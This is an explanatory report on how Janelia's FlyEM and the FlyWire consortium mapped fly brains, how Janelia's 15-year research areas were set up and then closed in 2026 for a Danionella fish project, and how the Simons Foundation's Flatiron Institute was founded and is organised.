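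Scheffer and colleagues made the 2020 map, which they call the hemibrain, from the brain of a single five-day-old female fly. They fixed it, stained it with heavy metals and set it in resin. A whole fly brain is about 250 micrometers on each side, too thick for their microscope, so they cut it into slabs 20 micrometers thick with a heated diamond knife. The knife destroyed only about 30 nanometers of tissue between slabs, so they could still follow a nerve fiber from one slab to the next.

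They imaged 13 of the 37 slabs with a focused ion beam scanning electron microscope. An electron beam images the slab's surface, an ion beam shaves off a layer a few nanometers thick, and the cycle repeats. The pictures stack into a three-dimensional image made of cubes (voxels) eight nanometers on a side. Because the image is equally sharp in every direction, software can follow a fiber wherever it turns.

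Graham Knott and colleagues had used this kind of microscope on brain tissue in 2008, but the commercial machines could image less than 0.01% of a fly's brain and became unreliable after a few days. Shan Xu, Harald Hess and others at Janelia rebuilt the control system, made imaging more than ten times faster and dealt with each known cause of failure, until a machine could run for years. Two of these machines produced the hemibrain's images, which contain 26 trillion voxels. A university lab would struggle to justify spending years making a commercial microscope reliable.

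The next job was to work out which voxels belong to which cell. Google did most of this with flood-filling networks, a machine-learning method that Michał Januszewski, Viren Jain and their colleagues there had developed. The program starts at a point inside a cell, classifies neighboring voxels as part of the cell or not, and repeats this outward until the cell is filled. The networks learned from about five billion labeled voxels in two of the slabs but did badly on the others, which looked slightly different. The team used a second kind of network to make all the slabs look alike before tracing the cells.

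Automated tracing can mistakenly break one cell into several pieces or merge two cells into one. Scheffer and colleagues measured the average distance over which the program followed a cell correctly. The first version, which joined fewer pieces, averaged 163 micrometers, with 0.25% of the total length lying in pieces that contained a false merger. When they let the program join pieces more readily, the average rose to 585 micrometers, but the share of length in pieces with a false merger rose to 27.6%.

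Earlier teams would have avoided this because merged cells were so laborious to separate. FlyEM had written software that let a person mark a few points belonging to different cells and then redrew the boundary at once, so mergers had become easy to repair. The tracing strategy therefore depended on the repair tool, and planning the two together was easier when one team was responsible for the whole pipeline.

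The team also needed software to find the synapses. In a fly, one release site usually faces several receiving cells, 6.7 on average in this sample. The programs found 9.5 million release sites and 64 million receiving sites. A trained person can check about 1,000 connections a day, so checking them all would have taken over 230 working years. Instead, the team trained detectors on samples that people had labeled, looked for regions where the detectors did poorly, and trained them again.

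People then corrected the cells by hand in three passes. They first looked for oddly shaped cells and split the false mergers, then joined the largest pieces until the main shape of each cell appeared. Finally, they attached loose fragments, starting with those that would change the wiring most. This took about two calendar years and must have occupied at least 25 people full-time on average. They could not finish every small fragment, and they gave priority to regions of scientific interest. The map includes both sides of about 85% of the contacts in part of the mushroom body, a center for learning, but 16% in the least complete of the regions that lie mostly inside the map.

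The finished hemibrain has around 25,000 nerve cells and about 20 million synapses. It covers a little over half of the central brain and leaves out electrical connections between cells, which the microscope could not show reliably. FlyEM released all of it, from the raw images to the wiring, and asked only that users cite the source. On the neuPrint website, anyone can look up which cells connect to a given cell in seconds, a task that often took months of genetic experiments or hand tracing before. Scheffer and colleagues compare this to the time when geneticists stopped sequencing the genes they studied themselves and began to look them up in public genomes.

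In a commentary, Jason Pipkin of Brandeis University, who was not an author, called the hemibrain the most detailed map of the fruit fly's brain to date (*Mapping the mind of a fly*, 2020). Schlegel, Bates and their colleagues called it a "step-change in both scale and accessibility", though Schlegel and Bates were among the hemibrain's authors.

### The male nervous system

FlyEM's largest map so far is of a male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the fly's whole central nervous system, including the brain, the optic lobes that process vision, and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven of Janelia's rebuilt microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels, about six times as many as for the hemibrain. Google's flood-filling networks again traced the cells. The map has 166,691 nerve cells of 11,691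 types.

Correcting the male map took an estimated 44 person-years, less than correcting the hemibrain, which was a sixth of the size. By that estimate, the work per voxel fell to about a seventh. The male map is also more complete, since about 40% of its detected contacts join two corrected cells, compared with about 31% in the hemibrain. This is the best evidence that a permanent team learns from one project to the next. Some of the gain must have come from better machine learning, which any team could have used, but FlyEM already had the microscopes, correction software and trained staff.

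Because the neck was intact, Berg and colleagues could follow signals from the eyes and antennae to the nerve cells that drive the legs. They also compared a male brain with earlier maps of female brains and found 262 cell types that only males have, 69 that only females have, and 114 that both sexes have in different forms. Many of these cells lie in the higher centers of the brain, while sensory and motor cells are largely the same in both sexes.

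### Who made the 2024 map

A 2026 NPR story, published by TPR as *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, attributed the map of "all 54.5 million connections" in the fly's brain to a 2024 project at Janelia. The number comes from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), which maps a whole female brain with 139,255 nerve cells. That map came from FlyWire, a project led by Sebastian Seung and Mala Murthy at Princeton, not from Janelia's FlyEM team.

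Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues, most of them at Janelia, cut an adult fly's brain into 7,062 slices about 40 nanometers thick and photographed all but 12 of them for *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018). They built two electron microscopes with arrays of fast cameras, which could image a slice in less than seven minutes, and a robot that loaded samples into a third microscope. Davi Bock, the senior author, ran a lab at Janelia and later moved to the University of Vermont. His group followed some cells by hand to show that the images were good enough for this, and put all 21 million images online for anyone to use.

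The Princeton group then took over. It realigned the images, traced the cells automatically with its own networks and built an online system in which many people could correct the tracing at once. From 2019 any fly researcher could join. Members of the project at first corrected the cells that interested them, and paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest. Gregory Jefferis's group at Cambridge and the LMB also led the naming of cell types, starting from the types proposed for the hemibrain. Dorkenwald and colleagues say they "built directly on the hemibrain" in this respect.

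Google played a small part in the 2024 map. FlyWire used Neuroglancer, Google's program for viewing such images in a web browser, but Google did not do the tracing. Janelia contributed more than the images. After 2018, Jan Funke, who was working there, helped develop the software that found FlyWire's synapses and predicted which chemical signal each cell sends.

NPR was right that a Janelia project led to the map, but Janelia did not draw the map itself. The word "all" is also wrong, because software detected about 130 million synapses in that brain, and the 54.5 million are only those that join two corrected cells.

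| Map | Hemibrain, 2020 | FlyWire, 2024 | Male nervous system, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About half of the central brain | Whole female brain | Brain and nerve cord |
| Images | Janelia | Janelia | Janelia |
| Automated tracing | Google | Princeton | Google |
| Correction by hand | Mainly Janelia | Princeton, Cambridge and volunteers | Mainly Janelia and Cambridge |
| Nerve cells | About 25,000 | 139,255 | 166,691 |
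| Contacts detected | 64 million | 130 million | 312 million |
| Contacts between corrected cells | About 20 million | 54.5 million | About 125 million |
| Effort on correction | Over 50 person-years | About 33 person-years | About 44 person-years |

The three projects used different software to find contacts, so small differences between those rows mean little. The 125 million contacts for the male fly are 40.1% of those that Berg and colleagues detected.

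The automated tracing is also hard to credit to a single institution. Viren Jain, whose Google group traced the hemibrain and the male map, had worked in Seung's lab at MIT, where the two published an early version of the method that FlyWire later used. Between MIT and Google, Jain ran a lab at Janelia.

### A project team or an open consortium

FlyWire matters for judging project teams because it produced a comparable map without one. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that FlyEM chose its microscope even though it was more expensive, slower and harder to operate, because images of separate slices were then hard to line up and trace. They argue that better software has since removed that advantage and that their map is about as accurate as the hemibrain, although it covers a whole brain and took fewer person-years. They have an interest in this comparison, and their figure of 33 person-years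 is a rough estimate, based on about three million corrections at an average of 79 seconds each. More than half of the cells in FlyWire are in the optic lobes, where cells are much smaller than in the central brain. Even so, a campus that wants to build large tools should take the point seriously, because FlyEM committed early to an expensive method and a cheaper one nearly caught up within a few years.

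Openness also brought FlyWire benefits that a closed team would have missed. Researchers published studies that used finished parts of the map while others were still correcting the rest. Some members noticed that a lopsided structure was on the wrong side, which led to the discovery that the 2018 images were mirror images of the real brain. Hundreds of people from more than 50 labs took part, and the project recorded every correction so that each person could get credit.

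But the volunteers did not finish the job. Scheffer and colleagues had warned in 2020 that when many labs each trace the cells they care about, some regions of the brain are traced well and others not at all. FlyWire dealt with this by paying people. Princeton used its own staff and workers at SixEleven, a company in the Philippines, while Cambridge used its own staff and a Swiss company, Ariadne. On average, a professional practiced on more than 200 cells before working on the real map. The consortium therefore had something much like a project team, spread over two universities and two contractors.

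Janelia made the images that Princeton and Cambridge used, and it imaged the male too. Its advantage seems to be greatest in slow engineering that has to work before anyone can publish a result. It has been smaller in tracing and correcting, where outside groups could match FlyEM once they had good images. The groups worked together on the male map. Jefferis is the paper's last author, a position biologists usually give to a senior leader of the work, and Gwyneth Card, who had by then moved her lab from Janelia to Columbia, is also an author. The groups matched 97.5% of the male's nerve cells to a cell type in one of the earlier maps.

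## How Janelia changed its research areas between 2017 and 2026

The fly maps go back to 2004, when Janelia was still being built. HHMI chose two research subjects that year, after researchers at Rubin's workshops discussed the opportunities and obstacles in their fields. According to C&EN's *HHMI's Janelia Farm Sets Scientific Focus*, scientists working on the first would try to explain in complete anatomical and mechanistic detail how a brain controls a task such as eating, walking or courtship, probably in flies, fish or mice. Those working on the second would develop microscopes and image-analysis software, especially for watching single cells at work in living animals.

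Rubin and O'Shea write that HHMI chose these two subjects because each had too little support given its potential impact and suited Janelia's unusual rules. By the same reasoning, Janelia should leave a subject once other funders take it up, but HHMI set no date for leaving either one.

### The drift toward ordinary science

Around Janelia's tenth anniversary, Rubin was asking how its scientists could get "out of our comfort zone" and keep doing work that nobody else would do, according to Janelia Research Campus. By 2019, he and O'Shea had written that, unless managers push back, the campus drifts slowly and steadily toward a conventional environment, where people look after successful programs and document their own achievements instead of taking risks together.

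They describe two pressures behind this. Scientists who have spent years building a productive field want to stay in it and enjoy the results. They also need papers that will help them get their next job. A group leader who responds sensibly to both pressures will write more papers of her own that extend work already known to succeed. Rubin and O'Shea had also found that they generally couldn't change people's working habits after hiring them, so reminding everyone of the founding principles would not have helped much.

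The diagnosis is plausible, but the directors give no data for it. They could have counted how many papers came from two or more labs in each year since 2006, for example, or how often labs started projects outside their specialty. Directors have little reason to invent a fault in their own institution, but these directors were arguing for a reform, and the diagnosis was their main reason for it.

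### Fifteen years for each question

In 2017, Janelia adopted what it calls a 15-year research model, according to its *About Us* page. Under this model, a research area is a scientific question that Janelia recruits around and commits to for about 15 years before moving on to another.

Rubin and O'Shea argue that Janelia should eventually leave every research area. If its tools and ideas succeed, the field attracts other funding and universities can continue the work. If they fail for long enough, Janelia should give up. Rubin and O'Shea say that nobody can predict when either point will come, or even recognize it at the time, so they wanted to set the end date in advance. They thought a deadline would also give the scientists in an area a sense of urgency and a common purpose.

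They settled on 15 years after looking at how much the first two areas had progressed in 12 years. Two areas are a small sample, and both were still productive, so they could not show when an area stops being worth the money.

HHMI planned to start a new area every five years and choose it by open competition, so that scientists anywhere could propose one. Once three areas were running, the oldest would close every five years as a new one opened. Janelia would grow from roughly 45 group leaders to 60. Tool-building and theory would be outside this schedule because every area would need them.

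Each of the three areas would probably have about 15 leaders. HHMI's call for the first competition allowed for 13 to 15 in an area, and Rubin and O'Shea expected the third area to add about 15. The other 15 or so of the 60 leaders would presumably build tools or work on theory. One area ends every five years, so an average of about three leaders a year would have to leave or change subject. If all 60 were divided evenly among the three areas, the average would be four a year.

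The limits on individual appointments would lead to slightly more departures than that. Of the 45 leaders in the three areas, about 30 would be early-career scientists who can stay for at most ten years, so at least three of them would leave each year. The other 15 would be senior leaders who can stay for at most 14 years, which adds about one more departure a year. An early-career leader who arrives in the first five years of an area can serve a full term before it closes, while one who arrives after eight years can serve at most seven. If HHMI kept to the schedule and hired early, few people would lose their jobs because an area had closed. The main effect would be that Janelia hired the departing leaders' replacements to work on a new question.

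This deals with the first pressure, since nobody can look after a successful program forever. It does less about the second, because group leaders still have to find jobs at universities that give credit to individuals, and when an area closes, many of them look for jobs in the same field at the same time. Rubin and O'Shea counted on HHMI's transitional funding to make the departing group leaders attractive to other institutions, but acknowledged that it would be hard to replace so many people gracefully and that Janelia risked giving up research known to be productive.

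### What HHMI did with the plan

The first new area, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, began in 2019. Its scientists study how the brain makes cognition possible. HHMI created it by reorganizing Janelia's existing neurobiology programs around more cognitive questions, rather than by holding a competition. It selected the founding scientists from group leaders already on campus, then recruited others. This was a cautious first step in countering people's attachment to successful programs. Under the plan, the area would have lasted until 2034, by which time Janelia would have spent 28 years on the neuroscience of circuits and behavior.

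The second area did come from an open competition, which HHMI launched in October 2018. The Federation of European Microbiological Societies posted the terms for its members in a notice titled *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus*. HHMI offered about $250 million over 15 years and asked for problems that would be difficult to pursue in ordinary academic or biotech settings. Applicants sent a two-page proposal by June 3, 2019. An international advisory board then helped HHMI choose semi-finalists, who could hold workshops at Janelia to develop their ideas and find collaborators. The semi-finalists were to submit 12 pages in January 2020 and present their proposals at a symposium in March.

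The budget comes to almost $17 million a year, or between $1.1 million and $1.3 million for each group leader. That is less than the roughly $1.5 million HHMI spent on each of its university investigators in 2007, although Janelia's leaders can also use its shared facilities, which may have a separate budget.

HHMI chose 4D Cellular Physiology, the study of how cells in organs and tissues are built, communicate and together produce the body's functions. The fourth dimension is time. Janelia started the area in 2022, so it should have run until 2037. Its head, the cell biologist Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz, was already a senior group leader at Janelia, so an international competition had put another insider in charge, though the subject was new to the campus.

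Rubin and O'Shea expected to select a third research area in 2024 or 2025, but HHMI does not seem to have held a competition for it. In June 2026 the *About Us* page still described the 15-year model and listed only the areas that began in 2019 and 2022.

In 2024 HHMI instead announced AI@HHMI, a program centered at Janelia that would spend $500 million over ten years on artificial intelligence in the life sciences. That averages $50 million a year, three times the yearly budget of the area HHMI advertised in 2019. Under an approach HHMI named "AI-in-the-Loop", AI systems would help scientists design experiments, run automated pipelines and collect data in a form suitable for training models, which would then be used to look for general principles in the data. HHMI planned to hire AI scientists, robotics engineers and data scientists to work with the labs.

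HHMI took proposals for AI@HHMI until October 4, 2024, from its university investigators, its Freeman Hrabowski Scholars (early-career faculty whom it also funds) and Janelia's group leaders. Outsiders could join only as co-applicants. HHMI would pay for the accepted projects in full and carry them out at Janelia. AI@HHMI committed Janelia to a new direction for ten years, but it had no biological question and was not a research area in the sense of the 2019 plan. HHMI's leaders had picked the direction before they asked for proposals.

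### The transparent fish

In June 2026 HHMI announced two projects under the title "Janelia's two big bets". In the first, scientists will try to record the activity of the entire brain of an adult Danionella, a fish, while it behaves. The second is an AI system that would suggest hypotheses, help design experiments and interpret the results. It continues the AI-in-the-Loop idea from 2024. Spruston, Janelia's executive director, told McMurray that the goal is to explore whether AI can "sharpen the thinking of human scientists". He also said the fish project will need such a system to handle its data.

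Danionella has no top to its skull, and its skin is transparent even in adults. Neuroscientists already put sensors such as GCaMP into fish and film the brain through the head, but mostly in zebrafish, which are transparent only as larvae, when they do much less than adults. In *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies* (Hamilton, 2026), Matt Lovett-Barron of the University of California, San Diego, says that Danionella swim in schools, court each other and defend territories, and that the males make a loud clicking sound. Fruit flies also have complex social lives, but an opaque shell covers their brains.

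In NPR's story, O'Shea says that Janelia's scientists have already monitored many neurons at once in larval zebrafish, whose brains have about 80,000 neurons. She says an adult Danionella has about 650,000, so recording its whole brain would mean monitoring about eight times as many cells. The story's figure of three times as many neurons as the fly is too low, because 650,000 is nearly five times the number in the FlyWire map of a whole fly brain.

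Janelia also plans to map every connection in the fish's brain. FlyEM's staff and their partners needed about 44 person-years to correct the map of the male fly's nervous system. At the same rate per cell, correcting the fish's map would take about 170 person-years. The estimate is crude because a fish's neurons differ from a fly's and automated tracing keeps improving, but even half that would be a very large job.

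Movement is another problem because scientists often immobilize the fish to image its brain. Lovett-Barron shows his fish virtual companions in something like a video game. Spruston wants to record from fish that swim freely, which he says will require serious engineering. O'Shea would be "ecstatic" if Janelia understood one complex behavior, such as schooling, in ten years. Rubin told Hamilton that the project may fail even with AI.

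Janelia expects the number of its scientists working on the fish Danionella to rise from about 10 to 100 or more. The whole campus had just over 350 scientists in 2019, so 100 would be more than a quarter of a staff that size. Janelia also plans to triple its fish space to 6,000 square feet, enough for thousands of new tanks.

### The areas that closed to make room

Janelia is closing both of its research areas to make room for fish research and ending its rodent work over about three years. Spruston told McMurray that six to eight rodent labs must wind down and that Janelia offered other labs the chance to change their research to fit the new projects. Janelia had 41 labs in 2019, so if the number is similar now, between a seventh and a fifth of its labs must close. Transitional funding of an additional $1 million for each will cost $6 million to $8 million, which is small compared with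 the $130 million the campus spends each year.

| Research area | How HHMI chose it | Start | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuits | Workshops in 2004 | 2006 | None | Became Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience |
| Imaging and image analysis | Workshops in 2004 | 2006 | None | Continued as tool-building |
| Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience | Reorganization of existing labs | 2019 | 2034 | Closure reported in June 2026 |
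| 4D Cellular Physiology | Open competition | 2022 | 2037 | Closure reported in June 2026 |

Both areas that HHMI set up under the 15-year model will close before their 15 years are up. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience was in its seventh or eighth year when Janelia decided to close it, and 4D Cellular Physiology was in its fourth or fifth. Even if both last as long as the rodent labs, until the middle of 2029, the first will end about five years early and the second about eight.

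Rubin called the decision a "major course correction". He told McMurray that the scientists in both areas were "first-rate" but that their work failed an important test, because it would have happened even if they were not doing it at Janelia. He and O'Shea had called this the deletion test in 2019, and defined it as whether anyone else would have done the work in the same period if Janelia had not existed. They were confident then that the campus as a whole passed. HHMI had also asked for this kind of work when it advertised the competition that led to 4D Cellular Physiology.

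Either the field changed very quickly, or the competition picked an area that universities could have handled, or Janelia's leaders now apply the test more strictly. HHMI has not published the comparison behind its judgment, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The judgment is most plausible for the rodent labs, because many universities study the mouse brain. It is harder to assess for the other labs in the two areas, some of which can apparently stay if they change their subject.

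The decision also conflicts with the argument for a fixed term. Rubin and O'Shea wanted one because they thought nobody could recognize, while it was happening, when Janelia's involvement in an area stopped being worthwhile. Seven years later, O'Shea was still president of HHMI, Rubin was Janelia's head of biology, and Janelia's leaders made that judgment about two areas at once. Rubin and O'Shea could reply that they had also warned of drift and said that only pressure from management could counter it. If they were sure that an area was no longer distinctive, it would have been wasteful to pay for it until 2037 just to keep to a schedule. By that reasoning, the term is a maximum, and Janelia can leave an area whenever its leaders choose.

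Scientists who had relied on the 15 years saw it differently. Two who have to leave told McMurray they felt betrayed, and asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One, a group leader in Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, said that Janelia had broken every promise of long-term stability. The other, who works in 4D Cellular Physiology, said, "I cannot trust HHMI anymore." Two people cannot speak for the whole campus, and those who lose their jobs will naturally be angrier than those who keep them. But HHMI did abandon the published plan, which supports their complaint.

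Spruston acknowledged that the change is hard on people who will not be part of the new program, and said Janelia was giving them a long time and a lot of money to move their labs. Three years and $1 million is generous by most employers' standards, but it does not fully replace what the leaders lost, because a scientist who expects ten years will choose slower experiments than one who expects five. Anyone who joins the fish project now has a reason to choose faster experiments, which could push Janelia back toward the safe, individual papers the reform was meant to discourage.

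Neuroscientists outside Janelia mostly liked the choice of animal. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford, who works with Danionella, said the move makes sense because neuroscience relies too heavily on the mouse. Lovett-Barron was excited, and both men stand to gain from Janelia's new tools. Kenneth Miller of Columbia, who has no such stake, thought Janelia had probably picked the right system for finding out how a nervous system produces behavior, but he had not known about the fish before and was relying on Janelia's description.

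Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington, who records from the brains of mice, objected to putting so much money into a "niche topic of uncertain value" when research funding is in such a bad state. The deletion test does not resolve his objection. Janelia may well be the only place that would put 100 scientists on this fish, but that could be because others think it a poor use of their time.

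Florian Engert, a Harvard neuroscientist known for recording from the whole brain of larval zebrafish, had raised a deeper doubt about a decade earlier. He told Smithsonian Magazine that researchers can find patterns, clusters and correlations in such recordings, "And then what?" He thought they ended up with a lot of data and little understanding. Janelia is trying to address this partly with the AI system, which is supposed to help scientists make sense of the data, and partly by recording from adult fish, whose behavior is rich enough to explain. Neither approach had produced a result in adult fish when Janelia made its announcement.

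Janelia also bypassed its own procedure for choosing an area. Lovett-Barron said the announcement surprised the small group of scientists who study Danionella, which would be odd if HHMI had held an open competition. An advisory board might have raised Engert's and Steinmetz's objections before Janelia's leaders committed. However, a competition takes about two years, and the only one HHMI has held so far produced an area that its leaders gave up after four years.

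Janelia is keeping its fly and larval zebrafish labs for now. Spruston plans to use them to test technology that the Danionella project needs, and he told McMurray it was too early to say whether Janelia would also phase them out once the new work is running.

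## How the Flatiron Institute was founded and organized

The Simons Foundation began with biology in 2013, had added four more fields by the end of 2020, and was still working on all five at the Flatiron Institute in 2026. It planned much less than HHMI, which studied older laboratories before it built Janelia. The Simons Foundation got the idea for Flatiron from one guest at a two-day meeting.

### From a proposal to an institute

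In June 2012, the Simons Foundation invited about 20 scientists to an inn in upstate New York and asked them which large collaborations it should support. Most suggested something in their own field. Ingrid Daubechies, a mathematician at Duke University, proposed an institute that would create mathematical tools and software for scientists who had more data than they could analyze. Jim Simons had spent his career on this kind of work, first as a codebreaker and then at his hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies. He thought the idea was "right up my alley", according to *The Flatiron Institute*, a chapter of the foundation's 25th-anniversary book.

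Daubechies had expected the foundation to set the institute up somewhere else. Simons told Williams, in *You Get Ideas*, that he had some experience managing people who look at data, felt he could oversee the institute, and wanted to join in the exchange of ideas. These reasons concern the donor more than the science, and they don't show that a university would have run the institute badly.

The foundation opened the Simons Center for Data Analysis (SCDA) in 2013 to work on computational biology. Its director was Leslie Greengard, a mathematician at New York University (NYU). Simons had offered him the job a few days after hearing him present. In 2016, the foundation decided to use the same model for other sciences. It renamed the SCDA the Center for Computational Biology and made it the first part of the Flatiron Institute. Simons, like Rubin, cited Bell Labs as a model.

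### Why the founders did not leave software to universities

Greengard explained the problem to Williams with an example from neuroscience. Researchers put electrodes into an animal's brain and work out which nerve cell produced each signal. A few electrodes running for 20 minutes used to produce about 200 megabytes of data. A thousand electrodes produce terabytes, and researchers need complex software to sort the signals. A neuroscientist can't take three years off to write it, and mathematicians wouldn't see it as an exciting math problem.

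So the lab usually gives the job to a graduate student or postdoc, who may not be an expert programmer. When that person leaves, nobody knows how to repair or improve the program. The lab's grant typically isn't meant for this kind of work, and academic careers depend on new papers. The Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute* argues that even a skilled programmer would therefore be unwise to spend years looking after old code. Joshua Bloom, a Berkeley astronomer with no connection to Flatiron, told Williams that many of his colleagues stick to safer computing methods, which limits the questions they can ask.

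The founders' argument closely resembles Rubin's complaint that universities would not hire people who built microscopes. It has the same weakness, because it rests on experience and the founders did not measure how much useful software universities abandon.

The Simons Foundation hired scientists and programmers together and paid them out of its own money. When the institute opened, Marilyn Simons promised that there would be "no 'publish or perish' here", according to the foundation's *New Institute Pushes the Boundaries of Big Data*. That is truer for senior staff than for junior ones. Flatiron lets senior mathematicians share their results through papers, conferences "and/or software", according to its 2025 call for applicants, *Research Scientist/Research Scientist* (2025). It asks fellows for papers and talks, and "possibly" software, according to its *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center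 for Computational Mathematics*. Fellows leave after two or three years, and many of them will apply to universities that still count papers, which Flatiron, like Janelia, can't change.

### Five centers and a computing core

The Scientific Computing Core, a separate group of engineers, runs the computers for all five centers. The opening dates come from the Flatiron Institute's *Center for Computational Neuroscience* (2025).

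| Unit | Opened | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2013, as the SCDA | Leslie Greengard, later Michael Shelley |
| Scientific Computing Core | 2014 | Nick Carriero and Ian Fisk |
| Astrophysics | 2016 | David Spergel until 2021 |
| Quantum physics | 2017 | Antoine Georges, with Andrew Millis |
| Mathematics | 2018 | Leslie Greengard |
| Neuroscience | End of 2020 | Eero Simoncelli |

Jim Simons and a few scientists he trusted chose the subjects. Spergel, then a department chair at Princeton, led a half-day meeting on computational astrophysics at the foundation, and Simons offered him the directorship the same day. Choosing a subject for the fourth center took longer. The foundation held workshops on subjects such as earth science and neuroscience, but Simons thought none of them "seemed quite right", according to the Simons Foundation (2018). The directors of the three existing centers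 then proposed mathematics. Simons doubted it at first, but they persuaded him that mathematicians would hold the institute together by working with everyone else, and Greengard agreed to move from biology to lead the center.

When space for another center became available, the institute chose neuroscience. According to the Simons Foundation's *Eero Simoncelli Leads New Center for Computational Neuroscience* (2021), Simons and the directors still regretted having passed the field over, and after a search and some "cajoling" they hired Simoncelli, an NYU professor who had been an HHMI investigator for 20 years.

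Outsiders could not compete for a center as they could for Janelia's second research area. The process for choosing centers depended on who took part in the discussions and who was willing to lead, and Simons told Williams that the foundation wouldn't pursue something he or Marilyn didn't like. A good subject without a supporter among the directors would have had little chance. But the process was quick, and the directors had to bear the consequences of their choices.

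The shared method also made it easier to add fields. Spergel pointed out that astrophysicists and biologists use the same equations to model fluid flow in galaxies and in cells. A programmer who speeds up one simulation may be able to help with the other.

Flatiron had 60 scientists when it opened and more than 150 scientists and software engineers by 2019. In 2026 the whole foundation had more than 500 employees, about half of them scientists, according to the Simons Foundation. The mathematics center had around 50 members, including support staff and visitors, and the foundation planned about the same number for neuroscience. Five centers of that size would have about 250 people, roughly the number of scientists at the foundation.

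### How a center works

Each center has a director and several research groups. The astrophysics center had two groups in 2016, one for statistics and one for galaxy formation. By 2026 it had eight, including ones for exoplanets, gravitational waves and machine learning, according to the Simons Foundation. The quantum physics center lists software libraries as a research area alongside its scientific ones. In January 2025 the neuroscience center had four research groups and a separate team of four people who wrote and maintained software for analyzing neural data.

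Some problems, such as galaxy formation, may need a large group. Stars and black holes affect the galaxy around them, but a simulation of a whole galaxy can't follow each one in detail. The galaxy formation group planned to simulate the small processes separately, such as how dense gas turns into stars, and use the results in larger simulations. Rachel Somerville, one of its two leaders, said the project was too big for any one researcher.

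Research scientists run their own programs and have a research budget. They also mentor the center's fellows and help select and review fellows, engineers and other researchers. Associate research scientists rank below research scientists and either develop their own programs or work with a group leader.

Fellows can seek a joint post at two centers by applying to both, and some senior posts are also joint. Whole groups have also moved between centers. Dmitri Chklovskii's group, which studies the algorithms that brain circuits carry out, moved from biology to neuroscience when the neuroscience center opened, and a team writing software for microscope movies of the brain moved from biology to mathematics. Such moves are easier when the centers share an employer, since nobody has to transfer a grant or negotiate with another university.

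The institute holds an autumn meeting for all its staff and has two seminar series, one of them on machine learning. The astrophysics center also pays for visitors to stay for one month to a year, and five months on average, according to *Sabbatical and Long Term Visitor, Center for Computational Astrophysics*.

### New leaders and new directions since 2021

The Simonses ran the foundation until July 2021, when they made Spergel its president, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Simons Foundation Has a New President for the First Time*. Jim Simons died in May 2024. Marilyn Simons chairs the board of trustees, which governs the foundation and therefore Flatiron. Having a Flatiron scientist as the foundation's president probably protects the institute's budget, but outside applicants for the foundation's grants may wonder whether they are competing with his old colleagues.

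Turnover has been lower among the center directors. Simoncelli still led the neuroscience center in April 2026, and Greengard has directed one center or another since 2013.

In July 2024 the institute opened the Initiative for Computational Catalysis, the first of a new kind of unit that lasts ten years. Its scientists study catalysts, substances that speed up chemical reactions without being used up. One aim is to find cheaper ways to make hydrogen from water without releasing carbon dioxide. The initiative began with eight people and should grow to about 25, according to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Launches Initiative for Computational Catalysis* (2024). Its director, Angel Rubio, also runs a Max Planck institute in Germany, and Timothy Berkelbach of Columbia is co-director.

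A Flatiron initiative is a little like one of Janelia's 15-year research areas, but it is a small addition to an institute whose main centers have no end date. If an initiative fails, Flatiron loses one team, whereas HHMI had to reorganize much of Janelia when it decided to close two research areas.

The best-known new project, Polymathic AI, began in 2023. Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist at Flatiron, had heard people at a physics conference predict that chatbots would solve major scientific problems. She doubted this because companies train chatbots mostly on text and images, and she proposed training large models on scientific data instead. Most AI models in science handle a single problem, but Polymathic AI builds foundation models, which researchers train on data from many problems and can then adapt to a particular one.

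The team released two of these models in 2025 (Tompa 2026, *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*). Walrus predicts how fluids and similar systems will behave, from merging stars to spreading colonies of bacteria. Its training data came largely from the Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations that scientists at Flatiron and elsewhere contributed. AION-1, an astronomy model, can estimate a galaxy's distance and mass and sort galaxies by shape, a task astronomers normally do by hand. Other members of the project are modeling solar flares and the effects of genetic mutations, and one group is studying how such models reach their answers.

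François Lanusse, who co-leads the astronomy work, told Tompa that nobody else had managed this at the same scale and that ordinary funding agencies would not have made it possible. He was judging his own project in an article his funder published, and other astronomers are now trying to build something similar. His claim is strongest if it means Flatiron built this kind of model a few years early.

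Polymathic AI also draws much of its talent from outside Flatiron. Its members come from NYU, Cambridge, Princeton, the French research agency CNRS and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as well as Flatiron, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Datasets Will Train AI Models to Think Like Scientists* (2024). The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Models of Science* lists 12 researchers, of whom only three have staff posts at Flatiron and four more are guests. The institute has given the project a base, steady funding and good computers.

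The foundation has also put more money into AI outside the institute. In October 2026 it announced a $15 million program with Anthropic and OpenAI to help mathematicians deal with AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Each company committed $5 million. The foundation decides who gets the awards, but the program depends partly on money and tools from companies whose products the mathematicians will be evaluating.

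### Which of Janelia's rules Flatiron shares

Flatiron shares Janelia's basic arrangement but has adopted few of its stricter rules.

The institute limits the size of whole centers, partly because of its building, but does not seem to cap the size of individual groups. The original plan gave it eight research floors for four centers, and the foundation expected a fifth center to bring the institute to its planned capacity. To get people talking across groups, Flatiron relies less than Janelia on small labs and more on shared methods, shared lunches, and a mathematics center that works with the others.

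According to the Flatiron Institute, senior posts such as research scientist have no end date, while an associate research scientist gets three years, renewable for up to three more, and can then be a candidate for promotion to research scientist. The open-ended posts follow from the founders' reasoning that software needs people who stay, though they may be less secure than tenure because the foundation could close a center. They also leave Flatiron without Janelia's way of making room for new subjects, since senior scientists can stay in a productive field for as long as they like. With the building nearly full, new fields may have to start as small as catalysis did.

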